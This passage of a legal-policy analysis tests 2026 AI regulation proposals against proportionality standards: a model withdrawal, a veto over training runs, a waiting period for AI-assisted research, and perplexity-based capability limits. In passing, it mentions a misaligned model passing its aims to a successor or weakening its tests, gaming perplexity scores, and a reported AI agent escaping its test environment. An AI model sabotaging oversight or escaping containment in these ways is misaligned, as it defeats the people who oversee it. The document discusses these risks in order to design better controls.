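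At the necessity step, a court could consider at least three milder measures:

- Vetted access. The government could have let approved organizations keep using the models, as it did with GPT-5.6. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale. Anthropic would have had to sort its existing customers first, perhaps after suspending access for a few days.
- Filters. Anthropic could have blocked requests for help with hacking and left everything else running. Much depends on who the feared attackers were, since Ansari rated only three of twenty deployment controls adequate against users with a state's resources.
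- A deadline. Officials could have told Anthropic what to fix and suspended access only if it failed to do so. Attackers could have used the models in the meantime.

None of these is clearly as effective as switching the models off, so the directive passes the European version of this step. It probably fails the American version, because the government would have to prove that vetted access was not enough for Fable 5, and its decision about GPT-5.6 two weeks later makes that difficult. The government could still succeed with evidence that Fable 5 was much more dangerous than GPT-5.6, or that someone was already using it for an attack.

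A judge would also want to know what changed between June 12 and June 30. If Anthropic spent those weeks adding a safeguard officials had asked for, 19 days looks reasonable. If nothing changed, the government would have to explain why models that were too dangerous for foreigners in June were safe enough for them in July.

At the balancing step, the suspension's short duration helps the government, although a court should ask how long it could have lasted when officials ordered it. The burden fell on every customer, including Americans, whom the directive did not mention. The loss of checks on power also matters. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes the June executive order as continuing a way of governing that relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rules. A deferential European court would probably still uphold a brief emergency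 measure if an expert assessment supported it.

Under EU law, the government could have more trouble with procedure than with proportionality. An authority must normally hear a company before deciding against it, and give reasons. In *Kadi* (2008), the Court of Justice annulled an EU measure freezing a Saudi businessman's assets because the EU had never told him what evidence it had against him. The Court accepted that a warning would have let him move the money, but held that he should have received the reasons soon afterwards. By that reasoning, in a real emergency officials could have acted against Anthropic without a hearing, as long as they then gave the company an explanation it could contest, in confidence if necessary.

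Anthropic would have had fewer procedural rights in the United States. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the ordinary law on challenging agency decisions, so the company would have had to rely mainly on the Constitution.

A series of such orders would be harder to defend than one emergency suspension. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the supposedly voluntary testing program had become a preapproval regime in practice, and cites Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Under the EU's Charter, any limit on a right must be "provided for by law", so people must be able to find out the rule in advance. If the standard is unpublished, companies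 can't comply with it and judges can't tell whether officials apply it equally to everyone.

Subsidiarity adds little in this case, because no state or city can control exports.

### Training: Amodei's power to block

Amodei wants the government to be able to block the commercial release, training or internal use of a frontier model that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public". Officials would have to follow a defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions like the one many people saw in June. He also wants a qualified agency to stop models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

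In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) points out that the two powers together come close to requiring a license to train, because the agency could stop a run even without imminent danger. The plan therefore resembles option C. It also includes the milder controls. Companies would have to assess each new model when they start training it or using it internally, government-approved testers would examine it, and evaluators would work inside the labs.

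The aim is legitimate, but the plan doesn't yet set a level of protection. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", which could mean one in a hundred or one in a million. By the reasoning in the Australian salmon case, a legislature should set the level before an agency starts refusing training runs. Otherwise the agency can call any risk unacceptable after the fact.

The power to block covers both training and internal use, so it passes the suitability step. Capability thresholds also don't go out of date as training-compute thresholds do. But nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists, so the agency would have to rely on the company's forecast or make the company pause training at intervals for tests. The tests seem more reliable, as long as the partly trained model already shows signs of the capability that worries the agency.

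Like option C, the power passes the necessity step under the European standard because no milder measure is clearly as good at stopping a company that wants to continue. The mandatory risk assessments and tests would also give officials the expert record required under *Pfizer*.

Amodei's main argument for legislation is that one unsafe company can put the public at risk even if Anthropic and most of the others behave safely. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as warning against trusting self-regulation "as a complete solution". This is a good argument against relying on voluntary promises, but it doesn't show that an agency needs a veto. A law could instead require every company to admit evaluators and let the government ask a court to stop a run they had warned against. Under the strict American standard, the government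 would have to prove that these measures are not enough, and nobody has tried them for long enough to know. The veto therefore fails that standard for now. That could change if labs went ahead despite evaluators' warnings, or if a court took too long to stop a run.

The hardest decisions would remain even with the promised process. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable given the state of risk assessment science. Lifland still supports the power because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. That seems a good reason for outside control, but it makes the burden of proof for each training run more important.

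At the balancing step, a veto, which leaves many developers in place, reached a stalemate with evaluators alone on the illustrative ratings used earlier. A European court would leave the choice between them to the legislature.

The plan does well on subsidiarity. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a floor, so states can go further in most areas. The federal government would then only have to show that the country needs a common minimum.

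### Internal use: a wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei's other proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models. Companies have used AI for small parts of this work for years. In the extreme case, each model would build its successor without human involvement or understanding, which Amodei considers dangerous. The proposed law would bar companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones until a waiting period had passed, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days. An agency could lengthen this period substantially.

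Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during those two weeks (Parekh 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*).

The danger is more than conjecture. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration is probably due to AI doing AI research. This evidence does not show that full self-improvement is near or that it would cause a catastrophe, but a European court would probably accept the evidence as a basis for precaution.

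Whether the wait is suitable depends on what it is for. Its purpose could be to slow AI development so that safety research can catch up. Two sets of estimates suggest that it would do this only modestly:

| Waiting period | Gould and Bostock | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later | AI automates all AI research about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
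| 60 days (Gould and Bostock) or 60–90 days (Lifland) | 126 days later | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that the delay is short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both sets of estimates come from models by the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also assumes, generously, that the wait would apply to every small improvement from January 2027.

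Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 126-day delay helps slow AI, so it passes the suitability step, but it can't be necessary for gaining a year because it gains only about four months.

The two-month wait is better suited to the other possible purpose, which is to let people examine a model before it influences its successor. A misaligned model that writes code for the next one could pass on its aims or weaken the tests, and the wait would give evaluators time to look for signs of that. The wait would not prevent an escape, however, because the model would still be running inside the company for other work.

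A careless definition of "significantly greater capabilities" could let companies avoid the wait. Suppose the law set the threshold at a 10-point increase on some capability index, and a company trained three models, each 4 points better than the last. None would trigger the wait, although the third would be 12 points ahead of where the company started. The law should compare each model with the last one that completed a waiting period. It should also let evaluators check work the company labels safety research, because better tools for monitoring an AI system may also help make it more capable.

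The law's purpose matters again at the necessity step. If the purpose is to have models examined, a company could propose that the wait end as soon as independent evaluators clear the model. A company whose model took 20 days to examine would wait at least 40 fewer days. Under the European standard, this alternative counts only if early clearance is clearly as reliable as the full wait. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, so the fixed period passes for now. Under the American standard, the same doubts would help the government, but it would still have to show that evaluators learn something important after they would have cleared the model. A few trial runs could settle this, and Anthropic's experiment may provide some of the evidence if its evaluators record when they make each discovery.

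If the aim is to slow AI, early clearance would defeat the purpose. The main alternative is then a cap on the computing power a company may use for AI research, which Lifland prefers to Amodei's capability thresholds. The wait is milder because it restricts only one use of one model for two or three months, while a cap would restrict every experiment all year. Lifland objects that the wait is too weak, and the estimates also suggest this.

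The largest burden may be the loss of some of the American lead. Amodei says that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Chinese companies continued at full speed, a delay of about four months would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead. This is a rough upper estimate, because Chinese companies also learn from American models and might slow down too. Amodei would protect the lead with export controls on chips, blocks on remote access to data centers, and better security for model weights. Those measures also impose burdens, which should also be weighed if the delay depends on them.

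The wait should survive balancing under a deferential standard despite its modest benefit, because it is as easy to undo as a temporary veto. But the agency's power to extend the wait needs an upper limit, since an unlimited extension would turn it into a ban on using the model for research.

### The charge of regulatory capture

White House adviser David Sacks has called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of an Axios column. Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control, for instance by keeping out their competitors. Sacks would leave more to the companies. In a September interview covered by CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he described the fear of AI as "becoming a panic" and said developers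 are responsible for making their technology safe.

A law can benefit Anthropic and still be necessary, so the company's motives don't settle whether the law is justified. The charge that the law protects incumbents matters at two steps of the test. If that were its real purpose, the law would have no legitimate aim. If protection were only a side effect, it would count as a burden, because fewer companies would compete and fewer outsiders could check the leading ones.

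Several features of the plan count against the charge. It exempts companies that are far from the frontier. Compliance would not shield a company from lawsuits, and states could impose stricter rules. A company that only wanted a friendly regulator would not ask for either provision. The wait would also restrict Anthropic's own research. It would hurt the leaders most if "significantly greater" means more capable than any existing model. If the phrase means more capable than the company's own last model, a challenger would also have to wait while catching up.

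Other features support Sacks. A challenger that reaches the frontier would face all the rules at once, while the incumbents would already have compliance staff and know the officials. An agency that needs rare expertise would hire many of its experts from the companies it regulates. Sacks could also point to Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which apparently sets a high bar for blocking a model.

Amodei's point about defection counters Sacks's preference for voluntary safety, but not his charge that companies would capture the agency. A legislature could better address that charge by limiting staff moves between the agency and the companies and requiring the agency to publish every decision with the company's name. If the agency later refused newcomers more often than incumbents on similar evidence, Sacks would have been right about capture.

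### Capability: OpenAI's limits and perplexity

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, propose that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes their two principles, which are that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that companies should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

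The yardstick they suggest is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed it as a shared measure a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. The tester shows the model a text piece by piece and records the probability it gave to each piece that actually came next. For *N* pieces with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, where *n* = *N*:

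> perplexity = 1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*N*)

If a model gives the first word a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, the product is 1/16, its square root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower score is better, so a limit on capability would bar any model from scoring below a set perplexity until its developer has shown adequate safeguards.

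Perplexity is easy to measure and gives a single number, and predicting varied text well takes a lot of knowledge. OpenAI calls it its "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. But it is a strange way to compare AI with people, who are poor at guessing the exact next word. Language models overtook them at it years ago, when no one would have called those models superintelligent.

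On December 4, Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but made three objections. All of them concern suitability.

Kaplan first objects that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes models capable, as the three Claude Sonnet models mentioned earlier suggest. A limit based on perplexity could therefore block a model that predicts text slightly better and allow a more capable one trained with more reinforcement learning. Austria lost the case about dental clinics because of this kind of inconsistency.

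Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game. Under a limit, a company would want its model to look worse. Suppose a model always gives the correct next word a probability of 0.8, which gives a perplexity of 1.25. The company could flatten the model's probabilities so that the correct word gets only 0.5. That would raise the perplexity to 2, although the model would still rank the same word first and could give the same answers. An inspector with access to the weights could catch this trick, so the limit would need inspectors inside the labs to work.

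The third objection is that a limit on perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. If that training makes models harder to monitor or more likely to pursue the wrong aims, the limit could increase the risk it is meant to reduce. The limit's suitability depends heavily on whether reinforcement learning is more dangerous than pretraining for the same gain in capability, which nobody has yet shown.

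Under the deferential standard, a legislature could probably use perplexity as one of several triggers for closer testing, much as the AI Act uses training compute. A rough screen does little harm if the only consequence for a safe model is more testing. Using perplexity alone to stop training is much harder to defend, and would probably fail even a lenient suitability step if companies could easily move their efforts elsewhere. Under the strict American standard, a perplexity limit on training would fail because it restricts some weaker models and misses some stronger ones.

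OpenAI's proposal also suggests a better measure, since Altman and Brockman think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A regulator could test that directly, for example by planting harmful actions in the records of AI agents and counting how many the company's monitors catch. Such a test would fit the aim more closely than a limit based on perplexity, and it would not restrict a capable model that people can monitor well. If these tests become reliable, the perplexity limit will fail the necessity step too.

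A constitutional court has no measure to review yet. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes, a researcher on online learning, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair if the companies decide for themselves when their safeguards are good enough, but too harsh if an independent body can refuse to raise a limit. In OpenAI's favor, Constantin reports that the company suspended work on its strongest models in September, after an AI agent broke out of its test environment, and that OpenAI says this set it back against its rivals.

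If the companies agreed among themselves, American judges would apply antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Its version of the necessity step lets a challenger win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefits with less harm to competition. But safety may not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because antitrust law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is dangerous. A statute that set the limits would avoid this problem and also bind companies that refused to join the agreement.

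The proposal has one advantage at the balancing step that the others lack. It could spread capability more evenly among developers, because a shared limit stops the leading company while its rivals catch up. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* itself says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. The advantage disappears if the limit binds companies but not a government's own AI project, or if only the richest companies can afford to demonstrate their safeguards.

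### The verdicts compared

| Measure | Steps passed | Steps failed or in doubt | Evidence that would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Suitability; legitimate aim, if the stated reason is genuine; European necessity and probably balancing | American necessity; possibly European procedure | What officials knew on June 12, what reasons they gave Anthropic, and what changed by June 30 |
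| Power to block training | Legitimate aim and suitability; European necessity; balancing, as a choice for the legislature | American necessity; no stated level of protection | Whether labs obey evaluators' warnings, and whether courts can stop a lab in time |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Legitimate aim and suitability; European necessity and balancing | American necessity, if evaluators can clear a model sooner; too weak to gain a year | When evaluators find problems in a new model, and how much the wait slows research in practice |
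| Limit based on perplexity | Legitimate aim; European suitability, if the measure only triggers more tests | Suitability as the sole limit on training; American necessity | Whether reinforcement learning is more dangerous than pre-training for the same capability, and whether direct tests of monitoring work |
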